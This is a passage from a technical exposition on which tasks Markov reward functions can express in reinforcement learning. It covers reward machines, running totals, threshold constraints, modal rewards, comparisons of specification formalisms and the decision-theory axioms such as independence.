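| Last road 1 | reward −1, stay | reward 0, go to "last road 2" |
| Last road 2 | reward 0, go to "last road 1" | reward −1, stay |

The van loses 1 whenever it repeats a road. With γ = ½, a van that repeats its road on every trip after the first loses ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

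| Behaviour | Value |
|---|---|
| 12 or 21 | 0 |
| 11 or 22 | −1 |
| Fresh fair coin at every stop | −½ |
| One fair toss between 12 and 21 | 0 |

Every Markov reward function gives the last two behaviours equal value, but the machine separates them because it pays for pairs of consecutive trips.

The usual theory applies only if the agent sees the machine's internal state as well as its own location. If it sees only "depot" or "shop", policies 12 and 21 are still the only optimal memoryless policies, but the reward is no longer a function of what the agent sees. Standard algorithms then lose their guarantees, as they do when an agent cannot tell two states apart.

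If every run ends after N steps, the designer can use the whole history as the state. The environment then becomes a tree, because only one route leads to each history. The designer can score each finished run in any way, give zero reward until the last step, and then give the score divided by γ^(N−1) to cancel the discount. The value of a policy is then its expected score, so this method can express every task that ranks policies by the expected score of their runs. It can also express every consistent ranking of the runs themselves, because the designer can give higher scores to higher-ranked runs.

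Basing the reward on the full history greatly increases the number of states. After 30 trips the van has 2³⁰ possible histories, about a billion, while the reward machine needs three internal states. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying only Markov rewards, since an agent would have to learn separately about each history. They also ask whether the state space must change too when the reward depends on history. Runs that never end have no last step at which to give the reward, and discounted rewards with a finite memory still cannot reproduce the jumps in value that some tasks without a deadline require.

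Even a reward function that depends on the complete history cannot express tasks that fail for other reasons. The expected score of a coin-toss mixture of policies is still the average of those policies' scores, so the reward function cannot express "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability", a floor on an expected value, or a penalty for variance.

### A running total

Many tasks about risk need only one fact about the past, which is how much reward the agent has already collected. Ávila Pires and colleagues call a version of this number the agent's *stock*. It starts at a value c₀ that the designer chooses, and after each reward r the agent updates it:

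new stock = (old stock + r) / γ.

Dividing by γ restates the total from the point of view of the next step. At every step t,

c₀ + return of the whole run = γ^t · (current stock + return from step t onwards).

If the designer wants a return of at least 2, c₀ should be −2. The stock then tracks how much return the agent still needs, discounted from the current step. With γ = ½ and a first reward of 1, the stock becomes (−2 + 1)/½ = −2. The agent still needs a return of 2 because its return from this step on counts only half toward the original target.

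To keep the return within a range, the agent has to track both ends. Suppose the return must lie between 2 and 3.

| First reward | Least the agent still needs | Most it may still collect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that can earn at most 2 per step can collect at most 4 from the second step onwards. After a first reward of 0 it must earn the maximum at every later step, while after a first reward of 2 it could stop earning. The two ends of the range are 1 apart at the start, 2 apart after one step and 4 apart after two, so a single stock does not describe the range unless the agent also knows the step number. Ávila Pires and colleagues allow several stocks at once, so the designer can keep one for each end. A run stays in the range exactly when the lower end's stock plus what the agent goes on to collect is at least 0, and the same sum for the upper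 end is at most 0.

Without discounting, an ordinary reward can then express any utility of the total. The reward at each step is the change in utility that the step causes, so the rewards over a run add up to the final utility minus the initial one. An agent that should collect exactly three apples would receive 1 for the third apple and −1 for the fourth.

If the number of steps is limited, each combination of state, total and step number has its own set of best actions, and the task passes the mixing test over these combinations. Without a limit, it can fail again. In an example from the paper, an agent can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait, and its goal is to maximise the probability that its return is above 0. Waiting one step and then taking the reward is as good as taking it now, so waiting looks optimal at every step, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. This is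 the same failure as circling forever between A and B. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their planning methods work for discounted runs with no step limit if small changes in the distribution of returns cause only proportionally small changes in the score. The average distance outside the range meets this condition, but the probability of being in range does not.

They also prove that a running total does not help with some objectives. Their main condition, *indifference to mixtures*, is closely related to closure. It requires that if one plan is at least as good as another from every starting combination of state and stock, it remains at least as good when the starting combination is random. If an objective violates this condition, there is an environment in which an agent that makes the best choice at each point ends up with a worse result overall.

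Maximizing the mean minus the variance violates closure under mixing. By this measure, a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 1 or 3 both score 1. If the agent is sent with equal probability to one of two rooms, each offering both options, a policy that picks the same option in both rooms scores 1, but one that picks different options scores only 0.75. More memory would not change this, because the agent already observes which room it is in and what it has earned.

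The running total also enlarges the state space, by an amount that depends on the discount. With rewards of 0 or 1 and no discounting, only 31 totals are possible after 30 steps. With γ = ½, every sequence of rewards has a different total, so 2³⁰ are possible. Learning algorithms therefore have to generalise between nearby values. Ávila Pires and colleagues report that one trained agent could finish the video game Pong with various specified scores. They set the target score through the agent's initial stock.

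### Several rewards with thresholds

A designer can also use several reward functions and accept a policy only if its value under each one reaches a threshold. Miura shows that this method can separate a finite list of good policies from a finite list of bad ones if and only if no bad policy's occupancy measure is a mixture of the good policies' occupancy measures.

This condition is easier to satisfy than the one for a single threshold, which the loop task fails because the diagonals of the van's rectangle cross. Several thresholds can separate the loops 12 and 21 from 11 and 22, because neither 11 nor 22 lies on the diagonal between the loops.

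Miura's example uses a discount factor of 0.9. The first reward function gives 1 for road 2 and 0 for road 1, and the second is its negative. The thresholds are 2 and −8, so a policy's value under the first function must be between 2 and 8.

| Policy | Value under the first reward function | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | no |
| 12 | 4.74 | yes |
| 21 | 5.26 | yes |
| 22 | 10 | no |

If all the policies on both lists are deterministic, Miura proves that suitable rewards and thresholds always exist, provided that no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one. For each bad policy, the designer can define a reward that is 1 for every action the policy would not take and 0 for the rest. The bad policy then has value 0, and every good policy has a positive value because it must depart from the bad one in some state that it reaches. The threshold for that reward can be the lowest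 of the good policies' values.

This method uses one reward function per bad policy, which is also Miura's upper bound. One threshold can often exclude several bad policies at once, but the bound itself can be very large, because even a small environment can have more than a million deterministic policies.

Thresholds can also require a policy to be random. In rock, paper, scissors, suppose three reward functions each give a reward of 1 for a different move, and the policy's value under each function must be at least a third of the maximum. Only the policy that plays each move with probability one third meets all three thresholds.

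The accepted policies are closed under coin-toss mixtures, because if the values of two policies reach a threshold, so does any average of them. They need not be closed under recombination, as policies 12 and 21 show, or under decomposition. For example, a van that tosses a fair coin at every stop has value 5 and is accepted, although it uses only the actions of the rejected policies 11 and 22.

Closure under coin tosses allows an unwanted behaviour here. A van that tosses one coin to choose between 11 and 22 also has an expected return of 5, so it meets both thresholds without ever driving a loop. Its return is 0 in half of its runs and 10 in the other half. A range on the return of each run would exclude this behaviour, but a range on the expected return does not. More thresholds on expected return would not exclude it either, because it has the same occupancy measure as a fair toss between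 the two loops.

Thresholds also give the agent a harder problem than maximising one reward. Miura's version only accepts or rejects policies and does not rank the ones it accepts, so an algorithm that searches for an acceptable policy may return the policy of the van with the fresh coin.

### What the agent could do

An agent told "You should always be able to return to the start" must avoid states from which it could not return, but it need not actually return. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, after the philosophical distinction between what happens and what is possible. They define a modal reward function as one that depends on the state, the action and the environment's whole set of transition probabilities. For example, it could give −1 whenever the agent enters a state from which the start is unreachable.

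Their theorem about these tasks shows that, in any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies exactly as the modal one does. It also shows that no single ordinary reward function does so in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

Both parts follow almost directly from the definitions. For the first, the designer substitutes the known transition probabilities into the modal reward, which leaves a function of state and action. For the second, a modal reward is vacuous if a single ordinary reward function can replace it everywhere. The remaining step is to show that tasks people care about are not vacuous.

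No single ordinary reward function can express the task of being able to return in both of the following environments. In each, an agent starts by choosing to enter room A or room B, where it can wait or try to leave. Only A's door opens from the inside in the first environment, and only B's does in the second. The policy "enter A and wait forever" produces the same run in both environments, as does "enter B and wait forever", so an ordinary reward function gives each policy the same value in both. But the task ranks the A policy higher in the first environment and the B policy higher in the second.

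Within each environment, the modal reward is an ordinary Markov reward function, so its set of optimal policies passes the mixing test. The test covers only one environment at a time, so it cannot detect this kind of failure.

Abel and colleagues found that the same thing can happen when the designer wants the same policies in every environment. In their example, the agent starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, and the task is to take action a in room 1 and action b in room 2. In one environment, action a keeps the agent in place and action b moves it to the other room, so an agent that follows the task ends up in room 1. In the other environment, the effects are swapped, and the agent ends up in room 2. A reward that depends only on the room must therefore favour room 1 in the first environment and room 2 in the second.

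Their proof covers only rewards of this kind, but they suspect that similar cases exist when the reward may also depend on the action. No such cases exist for exact sets of policies in which every state counts, because rewards of 0 and −1 work in every environment. They do exist for policy orderings. Suppose the van's owner ranks 12 first, 11 and 22 equal, and 21 last. With γ = ½, the discounted visits are 4/3 to the depot and 2/3 to the shop, so the penalty for a wrong road from the shop must be twice the penalty for a wrong road from the depot. Now change the environment so that both roads from the shop lead back to the shop. The discounted visits become 1 and 1, so the two penalties must be equal. No single reward function therefore works in both environments, although each has one that works.

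A designer who can list the possible environments can check whether one reward function expresses the task in all of them. Abel and colleagues combine the linear constraints from every environment into one program, which finds such a function or shows that none exists.

Skalse and Abate argue that writing a separate reward for each known environment is not enough. To write an ordinary reward for "always be able to return", the designer would have to work out which states allow a return, but reinforcement learning is meant for agents in environments that nobody has mapped. They also argue that modal tasks are useful when a robot trains in a simulation that underestimates some danger. Telling the robot to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves more margin than telling it to avoid only the unsafe states.

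In one algorithm sketch, the agent learns what is possible while it learns the task. It keeps estimating how well it could do a side task, such as getting back to the start, and these estimates enter the main reward. For example, the designer can multiply the ordinary reward by a factor that is 0 if the agent cannot get back and close to 1 if it easily can. This works only if the ordinary rewards are never negative. If every step has a reward of -1, a trapped agent gets 0 instead, so the agent is rewarded for getting trapped.

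Skalse and Abate expect the algorithm to find an optimal policy in small environments, but they have not proved this or implemented the algorithm. They worry that an agent that explores mainly for the main task may be slow to learn whether it could return.

### Comparing 17 formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compare these additions, except for modal rewards, with other ways of specifying objectives. They call one formalism at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of memoryless policies that the other can. They compare 17 formalisms and determine whether this relation holds for each of the 17² = 289 ordered pairs.

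Nine formalisms fall into three groups of three, and those within each group are equally expressive. The first group scores individual runs and averages the scores. It contains arbitrary functions of a run, functions of its return, and functions of several returns. A function of the return can express as much as a function of the whole run because the designer can choose rewards that make the return encode the run. If the rewards for the van's four combinations of place and road are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and γ = 0.1, the digits of the return record every step the van took, and a function can decode them and assign any score.

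The second group scores a policy as a whole, using a function of several expected values, of the occupancy measure, or of the policy's distribution over runs. These are equivalent because the occupancy measure determines a memoryless policy's action probabilities in every state the policy reaches, and so determines the distribution of its runs. To recover the full occupancy measure from expected values, the designer needs a separate reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, which means 400 reward functions for ten states and four actions.

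The third group ranks the same objects as the second but does not require a numerical score, so it can express strict priority among objectives, which a single score cannot always express.

The four additions fit into this scheme as follows.

| Addition | Most general form in the comparison | An ordering still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | reward machines | "never leave the room", with all policies that might leave tied |
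| Running total | any score of a run, averaged | "succeed with probability at least ½", with no credit for more |
| Several rewards with thresholds | any function of several expected values | strict priority among objectives |
| Dependence on transitions | Markov rewards | the loop task |

The second row fails because raising the probability of a better run always raises the average over runs. The last row follows from Skalse and Abate's theorem. In this comparison, the designer can choose a new specification for each environment, so a modal reward can express no more than an ordinary one.

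Each of the first three forms can produce every ordering that the form above it can. By contrast, reward machines, linear temporal logic, long-run average reward, rewards with a term for randomness, and functions of a single expected value can each express an ordering that the other four cannot. In linear temporal logic, for instance, a run either satisfies the formula or does not, so in a deterministic environment the formula cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies, which an ordinary reward function often can.

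The table's order assumes memoryless policies. If policies can use memory, reward machines can express some tasks that functions of expected values cannot. For example, every function of expected values gives the same score to the van with the fresh coin and the van with a single toss between the loops, but the reward machine for the loop task scores them differently. Subramani and colleagues note that their proofs that one formalism cannot express another all still hold for policies with memory, but some of the equivalences and inclusions do not, and they leave part of that comparison open.

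More expressive formalisms tend to be harder to optimise. Subramani and colleagues did not measure this systematically, but they suspect that the formalisms at the top of their ordering are intractable in general. Some of the equivalences hold only in theory. A standard floating-point number stores about 16 decimal digits, so the return that encodes the van's route could record only about 16 trips. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with limits on numerical precision, on the number of reward functions, and on how irregular the scoring function may be.

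A reward machine with few internal states is among the easier additions to train with, because ordinary algorithms apply once the agent can see the internal state. For rules that combine several expected values, Skalse and Abate propose adjusting the policy step by step in the direction that improves the combined score, which requires the rule to be smooth. The number of thresholds met is not smooth. A small change of policy usually leaves it the same, so the algorithm has no direction to follow. They would replace each threshold with an S-shaped curve. This lets the agent learn, but changes the task slightly, because exceeding a threshold still earns a little extra and narrowly missing one loses only part of the credit.

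## Should every legitimate task have to pass the test?

A legitimate task doesn't have to pass the test, because passing depends on conditions that a designer can have good reasons to break. Closure under coin-toss mixtures follows from independence, an axiom of decision theory that many theorists consider a requirement of rationality. Closure under recombination and state-wise randomisation also depends on how preferences carry over from one step to the next.

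### What independence implies

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed four axioms for preferences among lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance. They proved that preferences satisfy all four exactly when some utility function ranks the lotteries by expected utility. Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two lotteries or to find them equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles, and continuity is the axiom that strict priority among objectives violates. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries A and B with the same third lottery C does not change how they compare. Whenever p is above 0 and below 1, A must be at least as good as B exactly when the mixture pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as the mixture pB + (1 − p)C.

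Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axiom with two equally weighted coins. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer the coin that gives the apple. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend this by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it shows tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, the apple is better.

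Each policy produces a lottery over runs, so the independence axiom applies to policies too. Suppose A and B are both optimal. If we mix each with B, independence makes pA + (1 − p)B as good as pB + (1 − p)B, which is B, so the coin-toss mixture is also optimal. If A is better than B, mixing each with A shows that A is also better than the mixture. A mixture of unequal policies is therefore never optimal, so whenever a mixture is optimal, both of its components are too. Independence thus gives both closure and decomposition for coin tosses. The argument doesn't use continuity, which is why strict priority can pass.

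The argument requires the optimal policies to be equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that reward can encode only goals without incomparable options, meaning options where neither is better and they are not equally good either. Some philosophers think justice and mercy are incomparable. If a goal has incomparable options, two policies can both be undominated without being equally good, and a third policy may beat their mixture, which is how the set of undominated policies failed closure.

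Preferences can pass the test and still violate independence. Suppose someone likes chocolate best, finds apples and bananas equally good, and prefers a coin toss between an apple and a banana to either fruit. This violates independence, but the violation is among options ranked below chocolate. As long as chocolate is available, it is the only optimal choice, and that optimal set passes the test.

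Checking the test on every possible menu of options would expose this person, but passing on every menu would still not establish independence. Ranking by expectile passes the coin-toss test on every menu, yet it violates independence. With shortfalls counted three times, a sure 1 tied with an even chance of 0 or 4. If each is mixed equally with a sure 4, the sure 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 4, with an expectile of 1.75, and the gamble becomes a three-in-four chance of 4 and otherwise 0, with an expectile of 2. Independence requires the two to remain tied after mixing.

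### Preferences that carry over time

The van's owner can satisfy all four axioms and still have a task that fails the test. Suppose she scores a run 1 if the first round trip is a loop and 0 otherwise, and ranks policies by expected score. A coin-toss mixture of policies 12 and 21 scores 1, as independence requires, but the recombinations 11 and 22 score 0.

Miura suggests that sets of acceptable policies can violate independence, while Bowling and colleagues attribute the loop task's failure to a different axiom. The two diagnoses are compatible because they concern preferences over different objects. The owner's preferences among lotteries over runs satisfy independence, but they cannot satisfy it if they must rank occupancy measures, because the fair mixture of 12 and 21 has the same occupancy measure as the fair mixture of 11 and 22. Independence would make that shared measure both as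 good as the loops and as bad as the out-and-back trips.

Bowling and colleagues note that the four axioms already guarantee a reward function if the reward may depend on the whole history. Each step then pays the change in utility that it causes. To get a Markov reward, they add temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step and t·A the lottery A with that step placed in front. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

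u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

To state this as a preference, without assuming a utility function, they move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ(t). Each side then becomes a mixture, and the person must find the two equally good (written ~):

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A.

For example, if γ(t) is 1, a person with an equal chance of facing A or B must not care which one the extra step delays.

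To get the reward function, let B be the empty history, with utility 0. Then u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(A), so u(t) is the reward for step t and γ(t) is its discount. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse and provide a version of the theorem in the proof language Lean.

An earlier step cannot reverse the ranking of two continuations, so the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Each state can therefore have its own list of best actions.

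But the five axioms do not guarantee closure under recombination. "Reach the goal eventually" satisfies all of them. If arrival has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, and every other step has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, then a history's utility is 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Yet recombining "go, cross" with "cross, go" can produce an agent that circles forever. This happens because the discount is 1, which is also why D ≤ γD became D ≤ D earlier.

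### Two other sets of axioms

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use an axiom called memorylessness. If two lotteries start from the same state, putting the same past in front of both must not change which is better. They prove that, together with the four standard axioms, this gives every transition a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. The multiplier may exceed 1. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes it at 1, so that utility is a plain sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if γ(t) may be any positive number. (They also allow 0, but a step with γ(t) = 0 makes all continuations tie, which memorylessness forbids unless they were tied already.)

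In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) ranks pairs of a state and a policy to follow from it. He doesn't rank runs, because a run does not show the risks an agent took and escaped, or policies alone, because the better of two policies may depend on the starting state. One of his seven axioms, dynamic consistency, requires two plans that start with the same action to have the same ranking before and after the agent takes it.

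The task "reach the goal eventually" violates another axiom, horizon continuity. This axiom concerns an agent that follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another. It requires that, as n grows, the utility of doing so approaches the utility of following the first policy forever. An agent that crosses between A and B n times and then goes to the goal succeeds for every n, but an agent that crosses forever fails.

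| Source | What the preferences rank | Condition on time | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | a state with a policy | dynamic consistency, horizon continuity | may exceed 1 at some steps, but not in the long run |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | lotteries over runs in a given environment | memorylessness | any positive number |
| Bowling and colleagues | lotteries over histories, whatever the environment | temporal γ-indifference | from 0 to 1 |

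Pitis gives an example in which no fixed discount factor γ below 1 works. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. If γ = 0.9 and the reward function gives the best plans their correct utilities, staying on the middle path has value −20 and staying on the high path has value −30, which reverses their order. Pitis proves that the same reversal happens for every fixed γ below 1.

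Such preferences nevertheless pass the mixing test. Let U∗(s,a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and then following the best policy, and U∗(s) the best utility from s. Pitis shows that, for any fixed γ below 1, the reward

R(s,a) = U∗(s,a) − γ · (expected U∗ of the next state)

gives every action its correct optimal value. Each state therefore has the same best actions as under the original preferences, and horizon continuity ensures that a policy using only those actions is optimal.

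### When a coin toss seems better than either result

In an example the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967, someone must give an indivisible good to one of two equally deserving people. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, call them Robbie and Bobbie. If it makes no difference which of them gets the good, independence implies that a fair toss is no better than giving it to Robbie outright. Yet many people prefer the toss because it gives both a chance. A task that expresses this preference fails decomposition, as "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" does.

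Bradley and Stefánsson explain the preference by supposing that chances have diminishing value, so a half chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If a chance p is worth √p, for example, an outright gift is worth 1 + 0 = 1, while a fair toss is worth 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. They argue that rationality permits such a preference but does not require it.

The usual objection is that violating independence leads to inconsistent choices over time. Mark Machina's 1989 example of a mother with one treat and two children shows how. She prefers a coin toss to giving the treat to either child outright. Suppose the toss favours her daughter. The mother can now hand over the treat or toss again. If only the future matters, she should toss again, and the same is true after every toss.

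Machina answers that the mother can stop after one toss because her son has already had his chance. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, the objection assumes that a choice depends only on what could still happen, and that people value a plan only for the final results it gives in each possible case. They argue that someone who cares about chances can reasonably reject both assumptions. The mother's choice then depends on the past as well as on the chances, so her preferences also break the conditions on time unless the state records the toss.

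*Money-Pump Arguments* takes the opposite side. A money pump is a series of trades that each look attractive to a person with particular preferences but together are sure to leave that person worse off. According to the book, such arguments are compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but there is only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity. Continuity, which the mixing test does not need, therefore has the weakest support of this kind.

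Defenders of independence can also include fairness in the description of the outcome, so that "Bobbie got it after a fair toss" and "Bobbie got it because someone picked him" are different outcomes. A fair toss is then no longer a mixture of the two outright gifts, so it can be better than both without violating independence.

In reinforcement learning, this means enlarging the state. If the environment contains a coin and the state records the result of the toss, the designer can set a reward of 1 for obeying the coin and 0 for an outright gift. Tossing the coin and obeying it is then an optimal deterministic policy, so the task passes the test. An agent that picks Robbie or Bobbie at random without using the coin gives them the same chances but gets no reward, because the state does not contain the probabilities in the agent's policy.

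But this move can make independence empty. Someone could describe every prize by the lottery it came from, such as "an apple won in lottery 1" and "an apple won in lottery 2". Then no two lotteries would share an outcome, so no choice among them could violate the axiom. The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. That excludes arbitrary descriptions, but it requires first deciding which preferences are rational, which the axiom was supposed to help us decide.

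The mixing test has a similar weakness, since the loop task passes or fails depending on whether the state includes the last road. But enlarging the state, unlike redescribing an outcome, requires the agent to be able to observe the added fact and to learn what to do in every new state. A designer working with a given state can therefore still learn something from a failure.

### Is a single reward enough?

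Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that perception, learning and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve to increase an agent's reward. This differs from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about what goals are. An agent might develop perception or language by maximising one reward even if some other goal has no reward function, so the loop task is not a counterexample to their proposal.

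They do claim, however, that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and risk-averse or risk-seeking utilities. Weighted combinations cause no difficulty, but the claim about risk holds in general only if the state contains extra information, such as the total reward so far.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that intelligent agents need several separate rewards. They argue that a weighted sum of rewards can miss some of the best compromises. This is true of deterministic policies. For example, if policy A yields (1, 0) on two objectives, B yields (0, 1) and C yields (0.4, 0.4), a weighted sum always favours A or B over C. But choosing A or B with equal probability yields (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is better than C on both objectives, so an agent that may randomise needs C only if the designer cares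 about the result of each run. They also point out that no single number can represent a strict priority of one objective over another. That is correct for the full ranking of policies, but a single reward can still produce the right set of optimal policies.

Silver and colleagues prefer a single reward partly because a solution to the general problem also solves its special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, since a list of rewards may have only one entry. They are right, though a method for the general case may be harder to use.

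Their argument from biology is weaker. They conclude that a single reward signal could not combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. But a reward function can depend on how hungry or injured the animal is, so a difference in urgency alone does not rule out a single reward. They argue more convincingly that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when its priorities change. This advantage remains even if a weighted sum expresses the current priorities perfectly, so it does not depend on whether the task passes the mixing test.

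Abel and Ho treat reward as one language among several for describing preferences. Potential-based shaping changes the reward function without changing the preferences among policies that it describes. The designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Over a discounted run, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy.

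They also warn against combining behaviours when the aim is to combine goals. In their example, a rat has two possible goals: to get a big cheese and a small blue one, or to get the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best routes for these goals may take it straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. A rat that wanted all three would take a different route. The mixing test concerns policies optimal for the same goal, so passing it does not make it safe to average policies for different goals.

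A task that fails the test may still be meaningful in a language other than reward, such as temporal logic or a set of constraints. Abel and Ho compare such languages by what they can express and how easily an agent can compute with them. Markov rewards remain attractive for computation because they allow dynamic programming, which calculates each state's value from the values of the states that follow.

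### Judging a task by its best policies

Skalse and Abate object that agents in complex environments rarely find an optimal policy, so a reward must rank the imperfect ones correctly. Passing the test doesn't guarantee this. In the cliff example, a reward function has the right optimal policies but ranks the middle path above the high one. Failing the test is still just as serious, because if no reward function has the right optimal policies, none can rank all the policies correctly.

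When a task passes, the designer still learns something about nearly optimal policies. With a reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others, a policy's value is minus the expected discounted number of times it takes an unlisted action, so a policy with value −0.05 breaks the rules very little. These rewards don't distinguish a violation that wastes a step from one that sends the agent into a fire, but the designer can set the penalties at −1 and −100 instead. Any negative penalties leave the optimal set unchanged when every state counts, so the designer can choose them to improve the ranking of imperfect policies, though some rankings will remain impossible.

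Requiring a full ordering can also be too strict. The van's owner may have no opinion about which out-and-back trip is worse, and a reward function that ranks them either way would serve her equally well.

Turner (2022) raises a different objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward need not become the goal of a trained network. His argument concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the environment. In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training may strengthen its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up without giving it any interest in reward. Similarly, if the goal in training is always the only red object, the reward for reaching the goal also reinforces going to red objects.

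Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms converge to an optimal policy, but Turner notes that the proofs require conditions that real agents do not meet. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Expressing a task exactly therefore does not guarantee that training will produce an acceptable policy. Similarly, the tie between varied and repetitive language models did not determine which kind training would produce.

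Training can still succeed when a task fails the test. An owner who would be satisfied with either loop can reward policy 12 alone, and an agent that learns it will do what she wants. She needs a reward that makes both loops optimal only if she wants to leave the choice to the agent or use the reward to grade vans that someone else has trained. Turner's argument does not affect grading, because a grade depends on what a finished policy does, not how it was trained. But no Markov reward function can assign the top grade to both loops and lower grades to both out-and-back trips.
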